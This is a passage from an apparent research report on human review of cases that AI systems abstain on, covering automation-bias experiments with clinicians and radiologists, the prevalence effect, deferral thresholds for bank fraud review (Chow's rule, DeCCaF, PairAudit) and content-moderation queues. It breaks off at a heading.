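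Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure (severe trouble breathing). Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient may have several of these causes or none. An AI model gave a separate score for each cause. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions for the system to withhold. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. In place of a withheld score, the clinician read that the model "defers to you".

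Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the predictions and 134 saw the version with abstentions. The results below cover only the decisions that the 28 predictions addressed.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong prediction shown | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
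| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments. Before they started, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that a withheld score gives no information about whether the patient has the disease. Jabbour and colleagues think that some may have read it as a "no" anyway, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily than the one without. The survey also made clinicians rate each cause separately, so they could not overlook the withheld one. On a ward, where clinicians don't have to rate each cause, the problem could be worse.

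The three cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with the no-AI column. Misses rose in both AI groups, but tiredness or impatience later in the 20-minute survey could also have caused that. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could have been due to chance. With AI, the miss rate rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the others. Experience with such tools may explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

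Bondi's participants did better with a notice of abstention, while Jabbour's clinicians may have done worse. The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Bondi compared the notice with no notice among people who already knew that an AI was involved, whereas Jabbour's baseline was clinicians who had not yet encountered the AI. A notice can be better than no notice and still leave people worse off than if they had never expected help. Bondi's comparison is the relevant one for an operator who already runs an abstaining system. If the system splits a case into parts, the screen should also show which parts nobody has checked yet.

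### Wrong suggestions

A reviewer who sees the machine's guess is in much the same position as a doctor given ordinary AI advice, and the evidence on automation bias in that setting is strong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 breast X-rays to the standard BI-RADS categories, which rate how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

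| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. Weighted by the same split of correct and incorrect suggestions, accuracy was 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. Most of the readers therefore did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. They overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and for most of the wrong ones they either followed the suggestion or made a different mistake.

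*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with that comparison, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the number of readings called unremarkable fell with AI from 19 of 30 to 7 among inexperienced readers and from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced ones, and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, but the pattern by experience matches the mammogram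 results. It suggests that new reviewers brought in during an emergency, such as Coinbase's contractors, are the most likely to follow a wrong guess.

The evidence on advice from language models is thinner. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's list of possible diagnoses, while specialists did not improve. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and making the model reason at greater length did not restore it. The study was prospective but, judging by its description, not randomised. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites two randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the later one found a modest improvement.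 Both trials tested whether having the model helped, and neither result shows what doctors do when its answer is wrong. The copilot study, itself a randomised simulation, did find a sign of overreliance.

The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent, assured text makes a wrong answer more persuasive than a bare score does, though many people worry that it does and the worry is plausible. A test would need to exclude mistakes that people would have made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its count includes such mistakes. Bondi and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the share of people who agreed with the system before seeing its guess.

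### Rare targets and the reviewer's pile

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this in a laboratory task without AI, and psychologists now call it the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of images. Training does not eliminate the effect, which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found in airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and drivers among those affected.

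In a luggage-screening game, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. When targets are common, searchers raise more false alarms, as Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes.

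Abstention changes how common the targets are in the pile that reaches a person. Let π be the share of positives among all cases (cancers, frauds, animals), *a* the abstention rate and *s* the share of all positives that the system hands over. The share of positives in the pile is then

$$\pi_{\text{pile}}=\frac{s\,\pi}{a}$$

When a system abstains more often on positives than on other cases, reviewers see a higher share of positives than they would in the full stream. In Bondi's test set, about 30% of all the pictures showed an animal, compared with 46% of the abstained ones (603 of 1,297). A volunteer who switched from the full collection to the abstained pictures would probably miss fewer animals and report more that were not there, from the prevalence effect alone.

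The share of cancers among the cases sent to reviewers depends on which decisions the system keeps. A group of 10,000 women has 80 cancers at the rate in the Grampian breast screening, 8 per 1,000. If a program clears the 9,000 women who look healthiest and sends the other 1,000 to readers, with 76 of the cancers, the readers' share of cancers rises from 0.8% to 7.6%. If it also recalls 60 women with obvious cancers by itself, the readers get 940 cases with 16 cancers. That share is 1.7%, only about twice the original rate, and the remaining cancers are the ones that are harder to detect.

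Suppose a new scanner makes the first program abstain on 2,000 women it would otherwise have cleared. If they are typical of the cleared group, about one has cancer, so the readers now have 3,000 cases with 77 cancers, or 2.6%. Their workload has tripled and cancers are a third as common among their cases, and both changes make them more likely to miss one. When a surge comes from an increase in real disease, as may have happened with sepsis alerts in spring 2020, the share of positives holds steady or rises, and false alarms become the likelier error. An operator can estimate this share from a sample of finished reviews to learn which error to watch for.

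Prevalence is not the only influence on the direction of reviewers' errors. Jabbour's experiment compared results with and without AI on the same 28 predictions, so a change in how common the diseases were cannot explain the rise in missed treatments. The search experiments also do not establish how quickly reviewers adjust when the mix of cases changes suddenly.

*Individual differences* describes seven remedies for the effect that an earlier team tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. The team inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told searchers after each trial whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. A review team could do something similar by inserting known frauds or known cancers and giving the answer straight afterwards. The failure of paired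 searching suggests that a second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed.

### Time pressure, long sessions and the number of cases

None of these experiments varied the number of abstained cases. Bondi's participants each judged 80 pictures in 20 to 30 minutes, with the abstention rate fixed at 1%. Jabbour's clinicians treated nine patients in about 20 minutes and could stop and come back. Neither group had a queue, so the accuracies of 62% and 55% with an abstention notice were probably measured under better conditions than a remote assistant or a fraud analyst has during a surge.

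RSNA's 2023 press release on Dratsch's experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, reports that readers spent less time on each image as the session went on, which could reflect practice, carelessness or growing trust in the AI's suggestions. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that were present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, a reviewer with plenty of time can still miss things. That is consistent with the failure of the forced slower pace, which gave searchers more time but no reason to use it.

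Older experiments on vigilance, in which people watch for an occasional signal, also found that observers detect rare signals less often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those tests disappeared after a moment, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A reviewer of abstained cases can also look again, unless the queue is too long. Time pressure may therefore lower accuracy because reviewers, like the observers in those tests, lose the chance to look again. No experiment has tested this, and anyone who simulates reviewer fatigue has to assume how fast accuracy falls.

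An experiment that varied how fast cases arrive would not be hard to run. By the usual statistical standards, showing that accuracy falls from 62% to 57% takes about 1,500 judgements in each group. That is 19 people judging 80 pictures each, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers resemble each other. Bondi's 198 participants would have been enough to compare several arrival rates, with a visible backlog for some groups and none for others. Recruiting doctors or bank investigators would be far more expensive. For them, the nearest substitute is still the observational finding that reminder acceptance dropped among New York clinicians.

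### Loss of skill in Polish colonoscopy

A study of something else included an unplanned change in volume. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Budzyń's study measured how doctors performed on their own after working with AI on other patients, and did not test abstained cases or AI advice.

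The study was observational, and Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, urges caution because the patients before and after differed, it is unclear why some of them were examined without AI, and the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. However, the later group had more men (45% against 38%), and men in this study were much more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the growths that matter most, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a real decline.

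Workload is the other possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, counting those done with it. Busier or more tired doctors might find less. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of practice would lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change in habits is more likely.

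If the same 19 doctors did all these examinations and no others, each went from about three a week to fewer than six, which is too few to cause fatigue. They presumably had other patients, so their real workload is unknown. Fatigue would lead doctors to miss more on busy days and recover on quiet ones, while reliance on the AI's marks would lead them to miss more whenever the marks are absent. The study had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately, so comparing busy and quiet days would need more data.

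There is some evidence that AI changes doctors' habits. Critics and defenders of the study both cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI marked polyps, which suggests that they wait for a mark instead of searching. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and turn to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets the unaided skill lapse. In the reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and his co-authors call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

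An abstaining system might reduce reviewers' skill faster than the polyp detector did, because it removes the easy cases altogether. Someone who labels 1,000 difficult wildlife pictures a month instead of 109,000 mixed ones rarely sees an ordinary picture. No one has tested whether this makes people worse at the difficult ones.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. For a system that abstains, the equivalent is to give reviewers some of the cases it has decided, without showing them its answers. The hypothetical team that can review 500 cases a day and receives 400 could use its spare capacity for 100 of these practice cases. Like the sample checks in English eye screening, this would also find some of the system's unreviewed errors, about four a day. Practice cases can wait, unlike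 abstentions, so the team can skip them on days when the queue fills up.

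## Bank fraud review: setting the threshold from cost and a fixed number of reviews

A bank can calculate which payments are worth a human review if it can estimate the cost of a wrong decision and of a review. When its investigators don't have time to review all of those payments, the same calculation gives the most that one more review is worth paying for. The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely the automated system is to be wrong, which is hardest to get right just after conditions change.

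### The cost rule

Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected cost. The rule engineers now call Chow's rule comes from his 1970 paper. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system decides a case when the expected cost of its best answer is below a fixed cost of rejecting, and rejects the case when that expected cost is higher.

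For a bank, rejecting a case means paying an investigator, who may also get it wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, *h* the probability that the investigator's is, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. The bank should defer when

$$pL > c + hL, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > h+\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an error costs 200 euros, a review costs 6 euros and investigators get 5% of cases wrong. A review then costs 16 euros on average, 6 for the investigator's time and 10 for expected errors. The machine's decision costs more than that on average when its chance of error exceeds 8%, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.92.

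Payments differ in size, so a bank would do better to calculate the gain from reviewing each one:

$$g = L(p-h)-c$$

Reviewing a 2,000-euro payment with a 6% chance of machine error gains 14 euros. Reviewing a 50-euro payment with a 15% chance of error loses 1 euro, although the machine is more likely to be wrong about it.

The rule works only if errors and reviews are measured in the same unit, which Franc and colleagues describe as difficult in some applications. A hospital would have to put a price on a missed case of sepsis. A bank can measure card fraud in euros, but it can't use a cost in euros to decide which money-laundering alerts to leave unread, because the law requires it to report what it has reason to suspect.

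### 1,200 payments and 500 reviews

This example uses the same invented system, with 10,000 cases a day and a team that can review 500, but now 1,200 payments have more than an 8% chance of a machine error. The figures below are not derived from the earlier table of confidence thresholds. Each error still costs 200 euros.

| Chance that the machine is wrong | Payments | Expected errors | Average gain from a review |
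|---|---|---|---|
| above 22% | 500 | 200 | 64 euros |
| 8–22% | 700 | 91 | 10 euros |
| 3–8% | 1,000 | 50 | −6 euros |
| below 3% | 7,800 | 78 | −14 euros |

The bank ranks the payments by their gain from review, and investigators review the top 500. This saves 32,000 euros a day compared with no review. Reviewing a random 500 of the 1,200 payments would save about 16,000 euros a day.

The last payment to get a review has a 22% chance of error, and the next one in line has almost the same. Reviewing that one too would avoid 34 euros of expected losses, or 28 euros after the usual cost of 6. The bank could therefore pay an outside investigator up to 34 euros for one more review. In general, if one more review is worth *v* euros after its cost, the cut-off on the machine's chance of error becomes

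$$p > h+\frac{c+v}{L}$$

With enough investigators *v* is zero and the cut-off is 8%. With 500 places it is 28 euros and the cut-off is 22%.

The price of 34 euros applies only to the next review. Reviewing all 700 remaining payments at that price would cost 23,800 euros and avoid 11,200 euros of losses. If overtime costs 20 euros per review, the bank should buy overtime only until the cut-off has dropped to 15%, where a review avoids 20 euros of losses.

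The team could also hurry and review all 1,200 for the same pay. That would be worse than 500 careful reviews if hurrying raised the investigators' error rate from 5% to more than about 9.7%. No experiment has measured how fast reviewers' accuracy falls as cases pile up, so a manager can't assume that clearing the queue is better.

To rank a whole day's payments, a bank would have to wait until evening, and a customer at a till can't wait that long. The bank can instead rank smaller batches, say every ten minutes, or use a cut-off from recent days. But a cut-off from before the shift would send 1,200 payments to reviewers who can check 500, unless the bank raises it as the queue grows.

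U.S. Bank could estimate the value of one more review by testing money-laundering alerts just below its caps. Half of the transactions tested led to a report, so another review was evidently worth far more than it cost.

### What changes after a shift

Franc and colleagues compare the cost rule with two others that don't require knowing what a review costs. One limits selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides, and sends as few cases as possible to reviewers. They credit this rule to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. The other sets the share of cases the system must decide and minimises the errors among them. It is the natural rule for a team of fixed size, but they found no earlier formal definition of it.

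They prove that all three rules lead to the same procedure: the system decides cases whose expected error is below a cut-off and hands over those above it. Under the cost rule, the cut-off is the cost of rejecting, whatever the mix of cases. Under the other two, it depends on how many easy and hard cases there are. A limit on selective risk usually allows individual decisions that are much riskier than the limit. In the table at the start of this report, a threshold of 0.85 let through answers with up to a 15% chance of error, but the selective risk was 2% because most answers were much safer.

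Suppose 400 payments exceed 8% on an ordinary day before the shift, and the system gets 1% of the others wrong. The three rules respond to the shift as follows.

| What the bank fixes | Ordinary day | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 8%, from costs | 400 reviews, selective risk 1.0% | 1,200 reviews, selective risk 1.5% |
| 500 reviews | cut-off about 6%, selective risk 0.9% | cut-off 22%, selective risk 2.3% |
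| Selective risk of 1% | 400 reviews, cut-off 8% | 2,200 reviews, cut-off 3% |

With a fixed number of reviews, the queue looks the same on both days, but the errors among unreviewed payments more than double. The cost rule sends the team 2.4 times as many cases as it can handle, and the limit on selective risk sends 4.4 times as many.

The limit on selective risk also wastes reviews in this example. It sends investigators 1,000 more payments than the cost rule does, all with a 3–8% chance of machine error. The machine would get 50 of these wrong, and so would investigators with a 5% error rate. The bank would pay 6,000 euros for the extra reviews and still have 188 errors a day. The limit is met only because selective risk does not count the investigators' mistakes.

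A bank with salaried staff can combine the cost rule with a fixed number of reviews. It sends investigators every payment above the cost-based cut-off while they have room, and ranks the payments to choose which to send when they don't. On an ordinary day the team has room for 100 more reviews, which cost almost nothing extra because the bank pays the salaries anyway. The cut-off for those reviews therefore falls towards 5%, the point at which the investigators are no better than the machine.

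### DeCCaF: matching cases to analysts

Using a single 5% error rate assumes that every investigator is equally accurate on every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that estimates how likely each investigator is to get each case right and limits how many cases each one receives. Most of the team works at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

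DeCCaF starts with a classifier that estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent and a second model that estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge it correctly. The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input. It can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each case, which is what a bank normally has. In training, both models weight each mistake by its cost, so missing a fraud counts more than turning away an honest customer.

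For each batch, a solver then assigns every case to automatic approval, automatic rejection or one of the analysts. It looks for the combination with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each analyst can take. The bank can change those limits every day without retraining the models, for instance when an analyst is off sick.

Assigning a batch of cases together can lead to more correct decisions than sending each case in turn to the best reviewer who is still free. Suppose Anna and Ben each have time for one case. On case 1, Anna has a 95% chance of being right and Ben has a 90% chance. On case 2, Anna has a 90% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. If Anna gets case 1 because she is better at it, Ben has to take case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If Ben takes case 1 and Anna takes case 2, the expected number is 1.80.

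Some learning-to-defer methods train the classifier together with the part that decides whom to ask, so that the classifier specialises in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this. When analysts are unavailable, such a classifier has to decide the cases it learned to hand over, and it is worst at those. An overloaded review team would create the same problem.

### How the fraud test worked

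The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million bank-account applications generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent, and the mix changes over time. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF assigned only those. They used two alert thresholds, which flagged 5% or 15% of honest applicants on validation data, and three costs for rejecting an honest applicant, each measured as a fraction of the cost of accepting a fraudulent one.

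Each of the six scenarios had nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. The researchers compared DeCCaF with the classifier alone, with random assignment, and with an existing method that trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the best analyst who still has room. The figures are the average cost of mistakes per 100 cases, where one missed fraud costs 1.

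| Honest applicants flagged | Relative cost of a false rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Best free analyst | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

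Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, close to the gap between the last two columns. Each scenario had 25 variations, with different training records and different limits per analyst. DeCCaF was significantly better than the existing method in five of the six scenarios, and the comparison in the first row was inconclusive.

DeCCaF's advantage over the classifier alone is less informative, because the researchers decided how good the analysts were. They set the analysts' average costs around the classifier's and capped each at 70% of the cost of rejecting every flagged application. The comparison with the existing method is fairer, since both used the same analysts. But DeCCaF adds both a shared model of the team and optimisation of the whole batch, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

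The test also required every decision-maker, including the classifier, to take about a tenth of the flagged applications, so it shows whether DeCCaF chooses the right analyst but not whether it hands over the right number of cases. The limits kept the simulated analysts from getting too many cases, but the test could not show how overload affects people, because the simulated analysts were as accurate on their last case as on their first.

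DeCCaF had about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to learn from. An emergency recruit, such as one of Coinbase's contractors, would have none. The method could also send the hardest cases to the best analyst and make that person's results look poor. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh data when people's behaviour changes.

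Researchers use simulated analysts because real records are scarce. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two suitable public datasets with decisions from several real people, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and the other of 1,471 tweets. Their own dataset, *FiFAR*, is built on the same bank applications and includes 50 simulated fraud analysts. It also has 300 test scenarios in which the number of cases per analyst varies and some analysts are absent. One group of analysts relies heavily on the model's score, which roughly imitates automation bias. *FiFAR* limits each analyst's cases per batch, because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be impossible on a particular day.

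### Including reviewers' mistakes in the target

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used to test AI agents on clinical audits, counts errors by people as well as by the machine. If *C* is coverage, *a* the accuracy of the decisions that the agent makes alone and *b* the accuracy of the reviewers on the cases they get, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = C\,a+(1-C)\,b$$

READY looks for the cheapest review policy that reaches a target for *R*. It chooses the threshold on 375 cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, then tests that threshold, unchanged, on 375 other cases. A policy qualifies only if the lower end of its confidence range also clears the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies with the five-point margin qualified, compared with 46% without it.

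At the 76% target, the agent Claude Sonnet 5 kept 70.4% of the cases and was right on about 84% of them. The overall reliability of 85.6% assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, but nobody measured their accuracy. Under this assumption, no policy could exceed 90% reliability, and a target of 85% already required people to review more than 90% of the cases for every agent.

Chatrath and colleagues calculate that reviewers would have to be 67.7% accurate for the Claude Sonnet 5 policy to qualify, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. In the two experiments that tested real people on abstained cases, participants who knew that the system had abstained were right on 62% of the wildlife pictures and 55% of the treatment decisions. Those tasks differ from clinical audits, so the results do not show that the policies would fail, but they do suggest that 90% is optimistic. An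 operator could check whether its reviewers reach the required accuracy by having a second expert review a sample of finished cases.

The number of different confidence values a model uses also matters. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, and on the first 375 cases only a threshold that sent every case to review reached the target. Franc and colleagues' procedure handles ties by sending cases exactly at the cut-off to review with a certain probability. If READY had allowed this, Gemini could have met the target on those cases with less than full review.

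READY doesn't limit the number of reviews, so a shift in the cases would change how many are needed to meet the target. If the kind of case changes materially, the agent has to be retested on new cases with known answers. A bank may have to wait weeks for those answers because customers often report fraud late.

### When the error probabilities are wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A bank could use one threshold for approvals and another for refusals, which helps if it knows the model is overconfident about one of them. After a shift, the bank usually doesn't know this yet.

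The DeCCaF test contains a mild shift of this kind. With an unchanged threshold, the alert model caught 57.9% of frauds in the validation month and 52.1% over the whole period used to train and test DeCCaF. The estimates for analysts were even weaker in the two scenarios where false rejections cost least, ranking analysts' correct and incorrect decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF still had the lowest average cost in both, though only narrowly in one. Alves and colleagues point out that it could gain by choosing which cases to leave to the classifier, whose estimates were reliable.

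A higher error rate among the investigators can also reverse the earlier result. Suppose they get 20% of the hardest payments wrong instead of 5%. The cost-based cut-off for these payments rises to 23%, and the extra review that looked worth 28 euros would lose 2 euros. Payments that are hard for the model after a shift may well be hard for people too, so a bank should measure its investigators' accuracy on the hard cases before it pays for more reviews.

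Mistakes are harder to detect when the machine is confident. Suppose a new scam produces 300 payments a day, and the machine assigns each a 2% chance of error when the true figure is 60%. All three rules leave these payments with the machine, so the bank loses 36,000 euros a day to 180 errors. Reviewing one of these payments would gain 104 euros, compared with the 28 euros that the ranking gives for the next review.

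The bank could use 50 of its 500 reviews for a random sample of the payments it would otherwise leave unreviewed. Its losses would rise by about 1,700 euros a day, because it would no longer review some payments just above the cut-off. In a week the sample would contain about 15 errors, compared with 8 without the scam. That difference would justify a closer look, though a cautious bank might wait another week before changing its rules.

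In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) look for confident errors in a more targeted way. They worked with intrusion detectors, programs that classify network activity as harmless or as an attack, and added a type of attack missing from the training data. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases. The usual approach gives them the cases with the lowest confidence. PairAudit also uses each case's neighbours in the network, and looks for combinations of predictions that are unusual for a case with those features. For example, connections to many infected devices may be normal for a shared server but unusual for an office computer.

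Before deciding whether to replace a third of the review queue with such cases, PairAudit tests the swap on randomly chosen pairs. Reviewers check both cases in each pair, one that would join the queue and one that would lose its place. PairAudit adopts the swap if at least three pairs have favoured one case over the other and the results give at least a 95% probability that the rest of the swap would correct more errors. It rejects the swap if that probability is below 5%. The reviews for this test count towards the 10%.

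| New attack type | Reviews | Errors corrected, lowest confidence first | Errors corrected, Trust Score | Errors corrected, PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (random input to find weak points) | 2,531 | 225 | 201 | 328 |
| Hulk (flooding a web server) | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
| Denial of service for ransom | 1,419 | 440 | 399 | 781 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1,141 | 383 | 550 | 463 |

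PairAudit corrected more errors than the usual approach in all four tests and needed only 5–7% of the reviews to decide whether to swap rankings. Trust Score, an older method that compares a case with training examples of each class, did better than the usual approach on two of the attacks and worse on the other two. A bank could not know in advance which method suits a new kind of fraud, so it has good reason to test a new ranking on a few dozen reviews first. In the ransom test, the swap led reviewers to correct 461 more errors on the new attack but 121 fewer on familiar cases.

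Tao and Jiang also ran PairAudit on a network of physicists who had written papers together, where the proposed swap was harmful. PairAudit rejected it after 66 reviews in every run and corrected 23 fewer errors than the usual approach, out of 1,120. Adopting the swap without testing it would have corrected 257 fewer.

The PairAudit evaluation used security tests selected retrospectively, which may favour the method, and took the correct labels from the datasets, so the simulated reviewers never made a mistake. Random mistakes would mostly slow the paired test. It would be worse if reviewers missed the new attack for the same reason as the detector, because the proposed cases would then look harmless and PairAudit could reject a swap that would have found real errors.

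## Content moderation: a threshold that moves with the queue

Social media platforms send some posts to human reviewers, much as banks do with payments, but they have far more cases and a workload that changes by the hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that in spring 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. That is four million posts a month per reviewer, so software has to decide almost all of them. The paper proposes sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the congestion it adds, so the threshold for review rises as the queue grows.

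### Two thresholds

Moderation software scores each post for how likely it is to break the platform's rules. Platforms usually remove posts above an upper threshold, keep those below a lower one and send the rest to human reviewers. The software abstains on these remaining posts, and people can keep reading them while they wait for review unless the platform hides them.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, show how an operator can choose the two thresholds. They trained a hate-speech detector on English posts, then searched for the pair that needed the fewest reviews while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The search gave 0.031 and 0.80, so even a post that scores 0.04 goes to a person.

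Meta has published more about its review queues than most platforms. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a review job starts when a user reports a post or a classifier flags it. Each job joins a queue for its language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers take only jobs they have the skills for, so an idle reviewer who knows only English can't help with a backlog in Tamil. The order within a queue can depend on the post's predicted views, the severity of the violation and how long the review takes.

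*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combines many risk models into one ranking score. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting each model's weight because the kinds of violation change over time. According to Lykouris and Weng, the system automatically removes unambiguously harmful posts. One version keeps all the other posts in a pool and gives each free reviewer the post whose review should prevent the most harm.

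These papers describe Meta in 2021 and 2022. In January 2025 the company announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. It would also require much more confidence before removing a post, because it estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes. The announcement gave no thresholds or queue lengths. The changes could increase or reduce reviewers' work, because a higher threshold for removal pushes more posts into the middle band, while waiting for reports reduces the number of jobs that classifiers create.

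### When posts and staff fluctuate

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues kept their two thresholds fixed and ran the detector on three versions of 3,017 test posts: the original English, a mixture of Tamil and English of the kind bilingual people write online, and Tamil.

| Version of the same posts | Sent to people | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
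| Tamil–English mixture | 29.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

Suppose a review team is at 80% utilisation when all posts are in English. By these figures, it would fall behind once about 7% of posts were in Tamil, or 22% in the mixture, even if every reviewer could read both languages. The size of the effect on a real platform is uncertain because software wrote the Tamil versions, the researchers discarded about a quarter of the rewrites, and the detector was trained only on English.

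On the mixture, another detector in the same study sent slightly fewer posts to people (44.3%, down from 46.3%), but it wrongly flagged 43.6% of harmless posts, up from 2.9%. A rule based on queue size would not have detected this increase in false flags.

Makhijani and colleagues report that the number of reviewers at Facebook varies, as well as the flow of posts, and that the two often don't match. The standard formulas of queueing theory therefore did not apply, so they built a simulator. In one simulated example, managers move a queue to a site in Texas with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The site's work rises by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, and its utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343.

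With two fixed thresholds, the software sends the same share of posts to people on a night with two reviewers as on an afternoon with nine. At night the queue grows until the reviews come too late to be useful. In a quiet hour, reviewers may sit idle while the software decides posts they had time to check, just outside the review band.

### BACID

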